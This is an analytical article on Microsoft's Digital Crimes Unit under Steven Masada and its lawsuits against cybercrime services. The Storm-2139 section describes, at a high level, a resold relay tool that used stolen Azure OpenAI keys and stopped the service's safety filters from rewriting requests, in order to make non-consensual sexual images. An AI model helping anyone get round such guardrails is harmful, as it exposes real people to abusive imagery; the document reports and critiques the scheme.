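# Steven Masada and the leadership of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit in the generative AI era

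## The Digital Crimes Unit and its change of leadership, 2008 to 2024

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit (DCU) is a team of lawyers, investigators and analysts who use civil lawsuits to take websites, domain names and servers away from criminals. Steven Masada, a former federal prosecutor, leads it. Amy Hogan-Burney, a former FBI lawyer, ran the unit in the early 2020s and later became head of Customer Security and Trust, the part of Microsoft's legal and policy organisation that includes the DCU. Generative AI became widely available while these two were in charge, and the unit began handling a new kind of case. Masada signed the 2025 announcements about Storm-2139, a group that Microsoft accused of reselling stolen access to AI services, and the September 2026 announcement about EvilTokens, a fraud service built around AI.

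In 2008, Microsoft assembled the group that became the DCU, according to an interview on Microsoft's website with Richard Boscovich, the former prosecutor who directs the unit's litigation. In *A Peek Inside Microsoft's Global Fight Against Cyber Threats* (2025), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Masada said the unit had about 30 people worldwide and had brought 31 lawsuits since 2010, roughly two a year. With so few cases, the unit prefers targets that many criminals depend on.

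### How a disruption works

"Disruption" is the DCU's word for a court-authorised seizure of the websites, domains or servers on which a criminal service runs. Many of these services support phishing, the practice of tricking people into handing over access to an account, usually with a deceptive message. Phishing often leads to business email compromise, a fraud in which the criminal uses or imitates a trusted email account to redirect a payment. Criminals can buy or rent the tools for these frauds, an arrangement the industry calls cybercrime-as-a-service. An Egyptian operation that traded under the stolen name ONNX sold phishing kits by subscription. Microsoft's announcement of the seizure, *Targeting the cybercrime supply chain*, describes Basic, Professional and Enterprise tiers, with "Unlimited VIP Support" as an extra for Enterprise customers.

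A case begins with an investigation. In one that Hogan-Burney described in Afternoon Cyber Tea's *The Rising Risks of Cybercrime* (2021), a single customer complained about a business email compromise, and the unit used that customer's information to find 17 more malicious domains, whose names imitated real ones with look-alike characters. Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* (2023) describes more undercover work for a 2023 case against a seller of fake accounts, in which investigators made test purchases and reverse-engineered the seller's tools.

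Next the lawyers file a civil complaint in a US federal court. Often they do not know who the defendants are, so they sue "John Does" and fill in the names if they learn them during the case. They file under seal, which keeps the papers out of public view, and ask for a temporary restraining order, which holds until the court can hear both sides. Defendants normally get notice of such a request, but under the federal rules a judge can dispense with notice if the plaintiff shows that immediate and irreparable harm would follow before the other side could be heard. An order issued without notice lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Boscovich wants secrecy because defendants who were warned would move everything to other domains.

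His argument for seizing the domains came from asset forfeiture, the body of law under which courts take property used in crime. He reasoned that someone who registers a domain is in effect leasing property, and that a court can take it away from a tenant who uses it to do harm. Once a court issues the order, Microsoft has the companies that administer the domains transfer them. The unit then points the domains at its own servers, called "sinkholes", so that infected computers connect to Microsoft instead of the criminals. This cuts the criminals off from those computers and shows Microsoft who the victims are.

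The court unseals the case only then, and Microsoft commonly publishes its announcement the same day. So when the public first reads the accusations, a judge has usually heard only Microsoft's side. People accused of crimes abroad have good reason not to appear, and if the defendants never do, the court may never test the evidence in a contested hearing.

The lawsuit also lets Microsoft demand records from third parties through discovery. In the lookalike-domain case, the unit used discovery to get information from a provider about the people behind the fraud. The unit believed they were part of a network in West Africa, and Hogan-Burney said she planned to refer the matter to the police. She described these referrals as part of deterrence, one of four functions in the unit's strategy. The others were disrupting infrastructure, using what investigators learn to strengthen Microsoft's products,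 and communicating with customers and partners.

Criminals set up new domains after losing old ones, and applying to a court each time would be slow. Since 2016, when the DCU first sued hackers working for a state, it has asked judges to appoint a court monitor, an idea Boscovich said he borrowed from divorce proceedings. If a new domain meets criteria the court has already set, the monitor can hold a telephone hearing within 24 to 48 hours and the unit can take the domain down. Masada said the DCU did this in 2022 with Forest Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian group that hacked Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. The group was attacking Ukrainian targets, and the DCU went back to the monitor from the earlier case and seized the new domains.

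Some takedowns don't require a court order. Automated crawlers look for malicious servers that use Microsoft's code and send the hosting companies copyright notices like those film studios send about pirated films. Boscovich traces this idea to *Google v. Oracle* in 2021, which he describes as a ruling that application programming interfaces (the commands through which programs call on one another) are copyrightable. The Supreme Court only assumed this for the sake of argument and ruled for Google on fair use. A lower court, the Federal Circuit, had held Oracle's interfaces copyrightable in 2014. The notices can still work because a hosting company that ignores one risks liability, but their legal basis is less settled than Boscovich's account suggests.

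None of this requires police powers, because anyone who has suffered a legal injury can sue. Microsoft's injury is typically to its intellectual property; Masada said the unit's "primary basis is always in the IP space". In the ONNX case, for example, the Linux Foundation entity that owns the trademark to the real ONNX, an open standard for machine-learning models, joined Microsoft as a co-plaintiff.

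The DCU cannot arrest or imprison anyone, and an American court order has little force over servers in an uncooperative country. Hogan-Burney conceded in 2021 that her team could spend their "entire lives just taking down the infrastructure" without that being enough. The ONNX case supports her point. In November 2024, Microsoft seized 240 websites and, to deter others, publicly named Abanoub Nady, whom it accused of running the operation. In February 2026, Egypt's Economic Court sentenced Nady and other members of the group to two to three years in prison and fines of about $30,000, according to Microsoft's case list, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*.

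### From Hogan-Burney to Masada

Hogan-Burney joined Microsoft from the FBI in 2013 to manage the Law Enforcement and National Security team, which handles governments' legal demands for customer data. She later led privacy compliance as the European Union's data protection regulation was coming into force. She was general manager of the DCU by 2 November 2021, the date of the *Afternoon Cyber Tea* interview.

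Hogan-Burney then moved to a role above the unit. An undated biography, Lawfare's *Amy Hogan-Burney*, describes her as the DCU's former leader and a general manager in Cybersecurity Policy and Protection, a team that included the DCU. She had made that move by mid-December 2023, when SiliconANGLE (2023) gave her title as general manager and associate general counsel for cybersecurity policy and protection. She was still signing the unit's announcements then, so her name on one does not prove that she was running it day to day.

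Hogan-Burney's last move was to head of Customer Security and Trust. Tom Burt held that job in September 2019, when U.S. House of Representatives' *Tom Burt* (2019) described a staff of engineers, lawyers, policy advocates and cybercrime investigators. A joint byline of 23 April 2025 on Microsoft's blog lists Hogan-Burney as Vice President, Customer Security and Trust. Afternoon Cyber Tea's *How Microsoft Is Redefining Global Cyber Defense* (2025), released on 11 November 2025, describes her as Corporate Vice President leading the organisation, including the DCU. The subjects of her blog posts changed along with her job. Many of her posts in 2022 and 2023 announced seizures, and from July 2024 she wrote about spyware vendors, the alignment of national regulations and encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

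It is uncertain whether she still holds the position in December 2026. The latest post under her name dates from 1 May 2026. Her organisation produced the annual Digital Defense Report in 2025. In October 2026, Mike Yeh, "Vice President, Deputy General Counsel, Customer Security & Trust", and a deputy security chief signed the opening statement of the new edition (Microsoft, 2026). This is equally consistent with a handover and with Yeh signing for the organisation as a senior deputy. Yeh's title, unlike hers, is not that of a corporate vice president.

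Like Hogan-Burney, Masada had worked on the government's side of criminal referrals before he began making them for Microsoft. He clerked for Judge Richard C. Tallman on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and then worked as a commercial litigator at a private firm. He spent more than 12 years as a federal prosecutor in Seattle, where he investigated cybercrime and online fraud and eventually led the office's cybercrime and intellectual property team, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Steven Masada*. At Microsoft he first joined Law Enforcement and National Security, the team Hogan-Burney had once managed.

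Masada was promoted to lead the DCU sometime between about 2022 and November 2024. In the podcast of June 2025 he said he had been at Microsoft for about three years, so he probably arrived around 2022, and he spent some of that time on the other team. The earliest announcement firmly tied to him is the ONNX one, which Microsoft's blog archive lists under his name on 21 November 2024. He may have been in charge some weeks earlier, when the DCU acted against Star Blizzard, a hacking group that the British government and its allies attribute to Russia's security service. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (October 2024)* (2024) places that case in October. Microsoft's *Protecting democratic institutions from cyber threats* reports that the company took 66 domains through a civil suit while the Justice Department seized 41 more from the same group. It is also unclear whether Masada directly followed Hogan-Burney,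 because she had moved up by December 2023 and someone else could have run the unit in the interval.

His title has changed since. An undated speaker's biography, Council of Europe's *Steven Masada*, lists him as Assistant General Counsel and Director of the DCU. Microsoft's archive now lists him as Associate General Counsel and General Manager, even beside the 2024 post, but he may not have held that title then because the blog seems to show an author's current title on all of that author's posts. It also lists Hogan-Burney as a corporate vice president beside her post of 13 December 2023, when press reports gave her a lower rank. An unofficial copy of a Microsoft blog listing, whose newest entry dates from 27 May 2026, still lists Masada as Assistant General Counsel, so he probably received the higher title after that.

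### Storm-1152

The last disruption Hogan-Burney announced before Masada's name began to appear targeted Storm-1152, Microsoft's label for a group in Vietnam that sold fake accounts. The case is also the earliest that Microsoft now tags "AI abuse" on its case list.

The trouble surfaced in March 2023, when fraudulent Outlook and Hotmail accounts flooded a large Microsoft customer with free-trial sign-ups and caused outages. The customer blocked all new sign-ups from those addresses, according to Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud*. Microsoft alleged that Storm-1152 had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. The group also sold ways around CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Microsoft said the group's buyers included Octo Tempest, an extortion group also called Scattered Spider. Microsoft named three people in Vietnam as Storm-1152's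 leaders and referred them to US law enforcement.

According to Microsoft's original announcement, a federal court in New York granted the seizure order on 7 December 2023, and the company made it public on 13 December. Microsoft's case list instead dates these events to September 2023. The list may sometimes use the date of an earlier stage in a case, since it also dates the Star Blizzard action to September 2024, a month before the court unsealed it. That is a poor explanation here, because a plaintiff asking for an emergency order does not usually wait two months for one, so December is the safer date.

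Masada later called the case a success. He said in 2025 that the group was creating some 30 million Microsoft accounts a month at its peak. It rebuilt after the first seizure, but the unit returned to court and production fell to almost nothing. He added that Storm-1152 and a main competitor told their customers they would stop selling Microsoft accounts. On its case list, Microsoft claims a more modest reduction of about 60 per cent in fraudulent sign-ups. Both claims come from Microsoft, and they can both be true if the 60 per cent figure counts fake accounts from every source. In that case, other sellers kept much of the trade going.

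Hogan-Burney's announcement did not mention any use of AI by the group. It described criminals' activities as "largely automated" and mentioned AI only as a defence, in a line about improving the machine-learning systems Microsoft uses to detect fraudulent accounts. The closest thing to an allegation of AI use came from Microsoft's partner in the case, the bot-detection company Arkose Labs, which issued its own release the same day, *Disrupting the Gateway Services to Cybercrime* (2023). In a forum's copy of the release, Arkose executive Patrice Boffa reasons that accounts were appearing so fast that only "automated, machine-learning technology" could have made them, though ordinary scripts can also work quickly.

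By June 2025 Masada was saying outright that the group had "used AI in their tools" to get past CAPTCHAs, and the case list now refers to "AI-assisted techniques". The claim is plausible, since machine-learning software that recognises traffic lights in photographs was standard well before generative chatbots. But it describes image recognition applied to a login puzzle, not the kind of generative system that Storm-2139 would be accused of breaking into a year later.

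## The Storm-2139 announcements, December 2024 to 2025

A year after acting against Storm-1152, Microsoft accused a different group of stealing access to Azure OpenAI, the service through which businesses rent OpenAI's models from Microsoft, including the image generator DALL-E. Microsoft sued in the Eastern District of Virginia on 19 December 2024, and the case went to Judge Michael S. Nachmanoff, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Masada announced the lawsuit in January 2025 and wrote about it again in February, when Microsoft had identified some of the defendants.

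### The January announcement

The original 41-page complaint listed ten John Doe defendants, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025). Three allegedly ran the service from abroad, and the other seven were its customers.

On 10 January 2025, the day the court unsealed the case, Masada gave Microsoft's account of it in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*. He wrote that a "foreign-based" group had collected customers' credentials from public websites and used them to enter accounts with AI services. The group had then altered what those services would do and resold the access, with instructions for making "harmful and illicit content". The court had allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and Masada expected the seizure to yield evidence about who the operators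 were and how they made money.

The credentials were API keys, strings of characters that a customer's software sends with each request so that Microsoft's servers will accept it and charge the right account. Anyone who copies a key can use the service at the customer's expense. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a program with a simple screen for typing image requests and a relay server that passed them on with stolen keys attached, as though they came from the paying customer. Buyers didn't have to write any code. The program also tried to stop Microsoft's safety systems from rewriting requests, and it notified users when the filters had refused one.

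Most of what the press attributed to Masada that month came from his post. In an Ars Technica report that the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted on his blog, Masada explained the business a little more plainly, saying that the defendants built tools to bypass the guardrails, broke into paying customers' accounts, and combined the two into a fee-based platform.

That left open what the customers were making. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that "harmful and illicit content" could mean anything from abuse material to something Microsoft disliked, and asked why anyone would go to such trouble to use DALL-E 3 when better image generators existed. In February, Microsoft described what the customers had made. It also alleged that the group wanted to avoid paying for the service. Masada gave another reason in June, saying that stolen business accounts could produce images that a consumer service would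 refuse to make.

### The February announcement

Microsoft's second post, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, appeared on 27 February, the day the company filed its amended complaint. In it, Microsoft named Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam, and alleged that they were "primary developers" of the tools. It called the wider group Storm-2139 and said it consisted of creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and sold them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. According to Microsoft, many of the images were sexual, and some were intimate pictures of celebrities made without their consent.

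Microsoft had gone from ten unknown defendants to four named ones in ten weeks. Masada explained how on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast in June 2025. His team used information from the seized website and civil discovery to identify about a dozen main actors, then named the four it considered "most prolific and culpable". Naming them is the best-supported success in either post, though the identifications are still Microsoft's own.

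Microsoft's accusations against the four differed. It did not include Yuen in its claim of unauthorised access to its own computers, but linked Yuen to a version of the relay software built for Google's cloud service, apparently with stolen Google keys. The February description presented the users as people who generated prohibited images, but Microsoft accused only four of the seven of doing so. The other three, who appeared to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, had allegedly gained access without making anything that broke the rules.

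Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida. In its February post, it withheld their names "to avoid interfering with potential criminal investigations" and promised referrals to American and foreign police. The amended complaint shows that Microsoft also dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois, while keeping the right to bring them again, to avoid "entanglements" between civil and criminal proceedings. This is a normal precaution, because a defendant facing possible charges can refuse to testify in a civil case and ask the judge to pause it. But it removed a defendant within easy reach of an American court from the lawsuit. Microsoft had linked that person to the relay software itself, and three of the four named defendants to their own versions of it.

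### The images and the law

In the title of his January post, Masada described an effort to protect the public, but his first sentence was about the "safety and integrity of our AI services". He did not mention celebrities or sexual images. Microsoft gave prominence to the people in the pictures only in February, when it wrote of the "serious and lasting impacts" on victims. It declined to name the celebrities and kept the images and the written prompts used to make them out of its court filings to avoid spreading the material further.

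Those choices were sensible, because publishing the prompts would have shown other people how to make such images, and naming the celebrities would have sent readers looking for them. But nobody outside the case can check how bad the images were, or whether the defendants made "thousands" of them, as Microsoft alleged. Microsoft was less careful with the privacy of the accused. Its February post included a screenshot of a networking profile that the company attributed to one defendant, although the lawsuit hardly required it to publish this.

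Microsoft appears in both posts as the protector of the people depicted, but in court it had to show an injury of its own. Microsoft brought seven claims:

| Legal basis | What Microsoft alleged |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Unauthorised access to its computers |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (two claims) | Getting around the controls on copyrighted software, and supplying tools for doing so |
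| Lanham Act (trademarks) | Distributing images whose hidden data named Microsoft as their source |
| Racketeering law | Running a joint criminal enterprise |
| Trespass to chattels | Interfering with its computers |
| Tortious interference | Disrupting its contracts with customers |

None of these claims belongs to the women in the pictures. Two of the legal theories are inventive. The copyright claims treat the software behind Microsoft's content filters as a creative work, so bypassing a filter counts as copyright circumvention. The trademark claim depends on a label that Microsoft's service attaches to images to show that AI made them. Microsoft argued that the label could make people think it had approved the pictures. It may have, but the label was accurate about where the pictures came from, and this looks like one of the weaker claims.

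Both posts also ask for new laws and refer to Microsoft's 2024 white paper, *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*. In its foreword, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, singled out three requests. He asked Congress to pass a "deepfake fraud statute" for prosecuting scams that use AI and to require AI providers to label synthetic content. He also asked that federal and state laws on child sexual abuse and non-consensual intimate imagery cover AI-generated material, with penalties for creating it as well as distributing it.

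Congress met part of the last request. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also gave online platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate had passed the bill on 13 February, two weeks before Microsoft's second post, so the Storm-2139 case probably had little influence on it. The new offence covers publishing an image or threatening to publish one. It does not cover making an image and keeping it, and it does not appear to cover only selling access to the generator.

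By the end of 2025 Congress had passed neither a deepfake fraud statute nor a national labelling requirement, though California had adopted a labelling law for large AI providers in 2024. Labelling would probably have done little about Storm-2139, because the group's system, according to the amended complaint, could remove and replace the original data identifying an image's source. Prosecutors did not need a new law to pursue the alleged theft of access, because wire fraud and access device fraud, the basis of Microsoft's racketeering claim, were already federal crimes.

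### How the group got the keys

In January, Masada said the group had stolen customers' keys by scraping public websites where the customers had left them. Seven weeks later, however, Microsoft told the court that the precise way the defendants had obtained all of the keys "is unknown", and added in a footnote that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in data from breaches.

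Customers probably exposed some of the keys through carelessness. Jeremy Dallman of Microsoft's Threat Intelligence Center, who appeared with Masada on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, said that people had pasted code containing keys into projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, and that others had then copied the code with the keys still in it. Masada attributed the exposure to customers' "bad hygiene". Microsoft worked with GitHub to scan for the keys.

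But Microsoft chose how the accounts were protected. It acknowledged in the amended complaint that keys are the default way of logging in to most Azure services. It advises customers to switch live systems to Entra ID, its identity-management service, or else to monitor who has the keys and replace them regularly. If a company recommends one method but makes another the default, many customers will stay with the default, so their mistakes are fairly predictable.

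Masada said in June that the group's tools searched for keys to accounts where the customer had already lowered the guardrails, or where the intruders could lower them. "Bypassing the guardrails" therefore includes some cases in which the intruders did not have to lower them. Microsoft gives full control of its filters only to customers it has approved. A stolen key could give that control to someone Microsoft had not approved, so vetting customers was of limited use if the login did not establish who was using the account.

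Masada wrote in January that Microsoft revoked the criminals' access "upon discovery". According to Microsoft's amended complaint, the company discovered the misuse in late July 2024, and the group kept using stolen keys until at least 17 September, about seven weeks later. The group may have found new keys as fast as Microsoft cancelled the old ones, but "upon discovery" still suggests that its access ended sooner.

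A commenter on Schneier's post asked whether Microsoft was covering up its own mistakes. Nothing made public in the case points to a break-in at Microsoft. The evidence is consistent with a weak default setting and careless customers, though some thefts remain unexplained.

### The claim of a "powerful deterrent"

In February, Microsoft wrote that its legal action had disrupted the group and created "a powerful deterrent impact among its members". As evidence, it cited how they reacted after the court unsealed the case. People on channels Microsoft was monitoring speculated about who the John Does were and what might happen to them. Some posted the names, personal information and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails, several of them from suspected members of the group, that blamed other people.

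The lawsuit got their attention, seems to have frightened at least a few of them, and produced leads. But none of this shows that anyone stopped. Publishing a lawyer's personal details is retaliation, and people scared into quitting don't usually draw more attention to themselves that way.

The emails are even harder to reconcile with the claim. One sender, quoted in CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme*, told the lawyers that "the old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything" and pointed them to another set of people, "the real enterprise". The sender also identified a chat server allegedly offering Azure access for more than $100. Another sender wrote the day after the unsealing that a named person "is using and selling Azure". The senders had a strong motive to shift the blame, so their emails are weak evidence. But if they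 were telling the truth, people were still selling Azure access after Microsoft had seized the website.

Microsoft presented the emails as members of one group turning on each other, but rival sellers informing on their competitors could have sent similar emails. The distinction matters to the lawsuit because the racketeering claim depends on the defendants having worked together as a continuing unit. The amended complaint's most specific statement about their ties is that at least two of them were "known associates".

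Microsoft also expressed much less confidence in court than on its blog. In the amended complaint, filed the same day as the post, it called the defendants "a continuing threat" who "would likely resume their attacks" if they got more stolen keys. A company seeking a permanent injunction has to persuade the judge that the danger persists, even if it would like readers of its announcements to think the danger has passed. Still, if the complaint was right, the defendants had not been deterred.

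The amended complaint also gives reason to doubt how much the seizure accomplished. Microsoft wrote that the misuse would have continued beyond September 2024, three months before it sued, if it had not cancelled and replaced the customers' keys. Another passage, which still contains the placeholder "DATE", describes the group as active in some form in January 2025, so the seizure may have interrupted something. But at least for the thefts that Microsoft documented, the misuse seems to have ended mainly because Microsoft replaced the keys.

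Microsoft has not published figures that would help settle this, such as the number of stolen keys in use before and after the lawsuit. In June, Masada gave Storm-1152, where he could cite the fall in fake accounts, as an example of disruption leading to deterrence, but he made no such claim for Storm-2139.

Schneier (2025), in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, was lukewarm: "Not sure this will matter in the end, but it's a positive move." He wrote that on 13 January, before Microsoft had named anyone, and gave no reasons. The naming of four defendants counts somewhat against his doubt, since anonymity does much to make this kind of crime safe. He looks closer to right about the wider aim of deterring other people, because stealing access to AI systems was evidently still worth the effort in August 2026. That month two Microsoft researchers, Gund and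 Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, described attackers harvesting credentials by breaking into AI gateways, the software through which organisations route their requests to AI models. There is no sign that Storm-2139 was involved, and breaking into a gateway is different from picking up a key that someone left in public.

### Where the case stands

No judgment, arrest or criminal charge resulting from the lawsuit appears to have become public by December 2026. Law360 lists the case under "Does 4-10", the numbering in the amended complaint's caption, which suggests the court accepted the amendment. If the defendants never respond, the case will most likely end in a default judgment, which a court can enter without a trial.

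Any criminal prosecution depends on Microsoft's referrals to law enforcement. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) quotes Microsoft in February as still "preparing" them. By June, Masada said the unit had provided "extensive" referrals to the FBI, Europol and others. On its case list, which now calls the group FizzDogg, Microsoft claims to have "severed the group's revenue streams" but does not mention an arrest or a conviction. It reports such results for other cases on the list, including the prison sentences in Egypt over ONNX, so it would probably have reported an arrest or conviction here if there had been one.

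That does not rule out an investigation. American prosecutors often keep charges sealed until they can make an arrest, and Microsoft's decision to drop its claims against the person in Illinois suggests it thought a criminal case was possible. The ONNX sentences came 15 months after Microsoft's seizure, and about 18 months have passed since Masada said the Storm-2139 referrals had gone out. The four named defendants are harder to prosecute because, of the places where they appear to live, only the United Kingdom has a working extradition treaty with the United States.

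## AI in ordinary fraud and in the unit's own investigations, 2025 to mid-2026

Storm-2139 allegedly made its money by breaking into AI services. Between September 2025 and June 2026, the DCU announced five cases in which the criminals instead wanted passwords, payments, or a way to get malware past antivirus software. In the first four, Microsoft mentioned AI as something that made crime easier to scale or more convincing, while in the fifth the investigators used AI.

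### From target to tool

RaccoonO365 sold subscriptions to phishing kits that imitated Microsoft's emails and login pages. In an announcement on 16 September 2025, which it lists under Masada's name, Microsoft reported seizing 338 websites under an order from a federal court in New York. It said criminals had used the kits to steal at least 5,000 Microsoft credentials in 94 countries, and accused Joshua Ogundipe of Nigeria of leading the group.

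Microsoft mentioned AI in one sentence, saying that the group had recently "started advertising a new AI-powered service" called AI-MailCheck, meant to make attacks larger and more effective. Microsoft did not explain how AI-MailCheck worked or report that anyone had used it. It later wrote on its case list that the operators had "launched" the product, a stronger claim. The "AI" in the name may be marketing, since people who sell tools to criminals have the same reasons to use the term as any other software company. Microsoft also reports arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 but does not say whether Ogundipe was among those arrested.

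The evidence of AI use is firmer for RedVDS, which rented out virtual computers from $24 a month. Criminals used these machines, which ran unlicensed copies of Windows, to send phishing emails and host scam websites. On 14 January 2026, in another post by Masada, Microsoft (2026) announced legal action against the service in the United States and, for the first time, the United Kingdom. It linked RedVDS to about $40 million in reported American fraud losses since March 2025, and later raised the figure to about $70 million on its case list. One victim, the drug company H2-Pharma, lost more than $7.3 million to business email compromise.

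Microsoft wrote that criminals "frequently paired" RedVDS with generative AI tools, which helped them pick valuable targets and write believable email threads. It had also seen attackers use face-swapping, video manipulation or voice cloning to impersonate people in "hundreds of cases". RedVDS supplied the computers and its customers supplied the AI, so the headline of Euronews' *Global police operation disrupts AI-powered cybercrime subscription behind $40 million losses* (2026) wrongly described the subscription as AI-powered. The impersonations also look like a small part of the customers' activity. Even 999 cases would equal about half of one per cent of the more than 191,000 organisations that Microsoft counted as compromised by RedVDS's customers since September 2025. The comparison is rough, because Microsoft does not define a "case" and a good voice clone may go unnoticed.

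Tycoon 2FA, a much larger phishing service, specialized in getting past multifactor authentication, the login check that asks for a code as well as a password. The kit put a fake login page between the victim and the real service, passed the password and code along as the victim typed them, and kept the session cookie, a small file that tells a website the user has already logged in. Customers paid $350 a month, according to CyberScoop's *Global coalition dismantles Tycoon 2FA phishing kit* (2026).

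Microsoft and Europol acted against the phishing service Tycoon2FA on 4 March 2026. In Microsoft's *Defending the gates*, Masada linked the service to about 96,000 victims since 2023 and named Saad Fridi, whom Microsoft believes to be in Pakistan, as its primary developer. He mentioned AI only in arguing that countries should coordinate, because cybercrime "becomes more scalable through automation and AI". *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*, from the security company CrowdStrike, describes operators using generative AI to make convincing decoy web pages. The kit showed these to visitors who failed a location check, presumably to keep security researchers away from the phishing page.

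Fox Tempest, which Microsoft sued in a case unsealed in May 2026, sold a way to make malware look legitimate. Software publishers use code-signing certificates to prove who made a program and that nobody has altered it since. Microsoft alleged that two of the four John Doe defendants had created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to get certificates from Microsoft's signing service, according to internetcases, a blog about internet law. Fox Tempest's customers paid thousands of dollars to upload malware and get it back signed.

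Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* gives the fullest account of where AI fits. A single group once had to carry out an attack from start to finish, but criminals can now buy the stages separately and combine them. Fox Tempest's customers spread their signed malware through malicious advertisements and manipulated search results, and AI "helped generate and refine these campaigns", though Microsoft gave no example or count. The separate sale of these stages explains why AI became a smaller part of the announcements even as Microsoft described criminals' use of it as more common. If an attack consists of rented computers, a rented phishing page and a bought certificate, AI is one more component, and the DCU can do more damage by seizing one of the others.

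### Copilot and the racketeering claim

Amadey and StealC are malware that different criminals wrote and rented out. Amadey infects a computer and installs other programs, often including StealC, which copies saved passwords and session cookies. Microsoft sued five John Does in federal court in Miami on 10 June 2026 and got a temporary restraining order the next day, according to the court papers listed in its *Amadey-StealC* (2026). It announced the case on 24 June.

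Masada almost certainly signed Microsoft's announcement, *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI*. CyberScoop's *In a first, a court takedown goes after two cybercrime tools* quotes sentences from it as his, and ITPro's *This operation marked a shift in strategy* attributes to him the announcement's account of how investigators used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

Microsoft's technical post *StealC and Amadey* (2026) describes that work more precisely. Malware authors usually scramble the important text in their programs, including the addresses of the servers that control infected machines, and analysts can spend hours recovering it. The DCU built an AI agent to analyse the programs' functions and prompted a model to write a script that unscrambled the text and extracted the settings. Investigators then used Copilot to find server addresses in the disassembled code and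 to help write software that confirmed the servers were active. This check matters because a model can misread code, and a wrong address in a seizure order could take an innocent business offline. Microsoft says the AI cut "hours or days" of work to minutes, but it published no timings or error rates.

How much AI contributed to the central discovery is less clear. In its announcement, Microsoft first credits "AI-assisted analysis" with revealing that the two tools relied on the same infrastructure. It later says that Microsoft and its partners had been tracking Amadey while Europol and others investigated StealC, and that combining their records "made it possible to identify the connections". Both accounts can be true, since investigators have to extract the addresses before they can compare them. But researchers already knew that criminals used the tools together. In December 2025 the security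 company Trellix had described an attack in which Amadey installed StealC, which then communicated with its own servers.

Microsoft's lawyers used the shared infrastructure to plead a single conspiracy under RICO, the racketeering statute. The DCU had already used RICO against Storm-2139 and Fox Tempest, but joining two separately written products in one claim was new, and it may be the part of the case most open to challenge. In *Boyle v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an informal racketeering enterprise needs a purpose, relationships among its members and enough time to pursue the purpose. Microsoft itself wrote that the people behind such tools "may never interact directly". Their use of the same servers could be evidence of a relationship, or could show only that they used the same hosting provider. The court granted a preliminary injunction on 7 July, but Microsoft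 had also alleged computer intrusion and intellectual property violations, which might support the order without the conspiracy claim.

Microsoft disrupted more than 200 control servers. By the time of the announcement, it had identified more than 18,000 victims' computers and cut them off from the criminals, about an eighth of the 140,000 infections it had counted in the first two weeks of May. StealC can delete itself after copying a victim's data, so it may already have been gone from many of the other machines, but the criminals would still have had their owners' passwords.

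### What the "AI abuse" label covers

In July 2026, Microsoft's case list had the tag "AI abuse" on Storm-1152, Storm-2139, RaccoonO365 and RedVDS. Of these, Microsoft accused only Storm-2139 of abusing an AI service in the ordinary sense. Microsoft seems to have tagged Storm-1152 and RaccoonO365 because the sellers had allegedly built AI into their products, or at least advertised it. It tagged RedVDS because customers used AI alongside the product.

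Microsoft has not applied that last standard consistently. It says Fox Tempest's customers also had help from AI, yet that case has no tag. Neither does the Tycoon 2FA case, although CrowdStrike found the operators themselves using AI. Anyone who measured AI abuse by the tags would conclude that it stopped after January 2026, just as Microsoft was warning that AI helped attacks reach more people. The tags also don't cover the unit's own use of Copilot, which Microsoft presents as a success in the Amadey and StealC entry.

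### Masada, Farrell and Hogan-Burney

Masada had a narrower idea of an AI case in 2025. On a Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast panel recorded at that year's RSA Conference, a large security industry event, he said the unit had taken "two actions" in AI-related cases. One was against Storm-2139, and the other was probably against Storm-1152, whose use of AI he also described. He called the contest over guardrails "a little bit of cat and mouse", but when he explained how to disrupt criminals effectively, he talked about their supply chain. He had settled on that strategy before he applied it to sellers such as RedVDS.

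Sean Farrell, another Microsoft lawyer, spoke at the same conference on 30 April 2025. Farrell founded and led a cyber law unit in the FBI's Office of the General Counsel, investigated fraud at Amazon and became lead counsel of the DCU's Cybercrime Enforcement Team, according to American University's *Sean Farrell*. By the time of the conference he was lead counsel for AI and national security strategy (Friedman, 2025, *Stakeholders identify opportunities to use artificial intelligence for combatting cyber crime*). Although the panel was about AI, Farrell described "an evolution in the past 10 years" towards cybercrime-as-a-service, which had opened cybercrime to anyone who wanted to take part. Most of those ten years came before generative AI was widely available. He has since made a similar point about RaccoonO365, arguing that the public may not appreciate how much such services help people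 who want to deploy ransomware.

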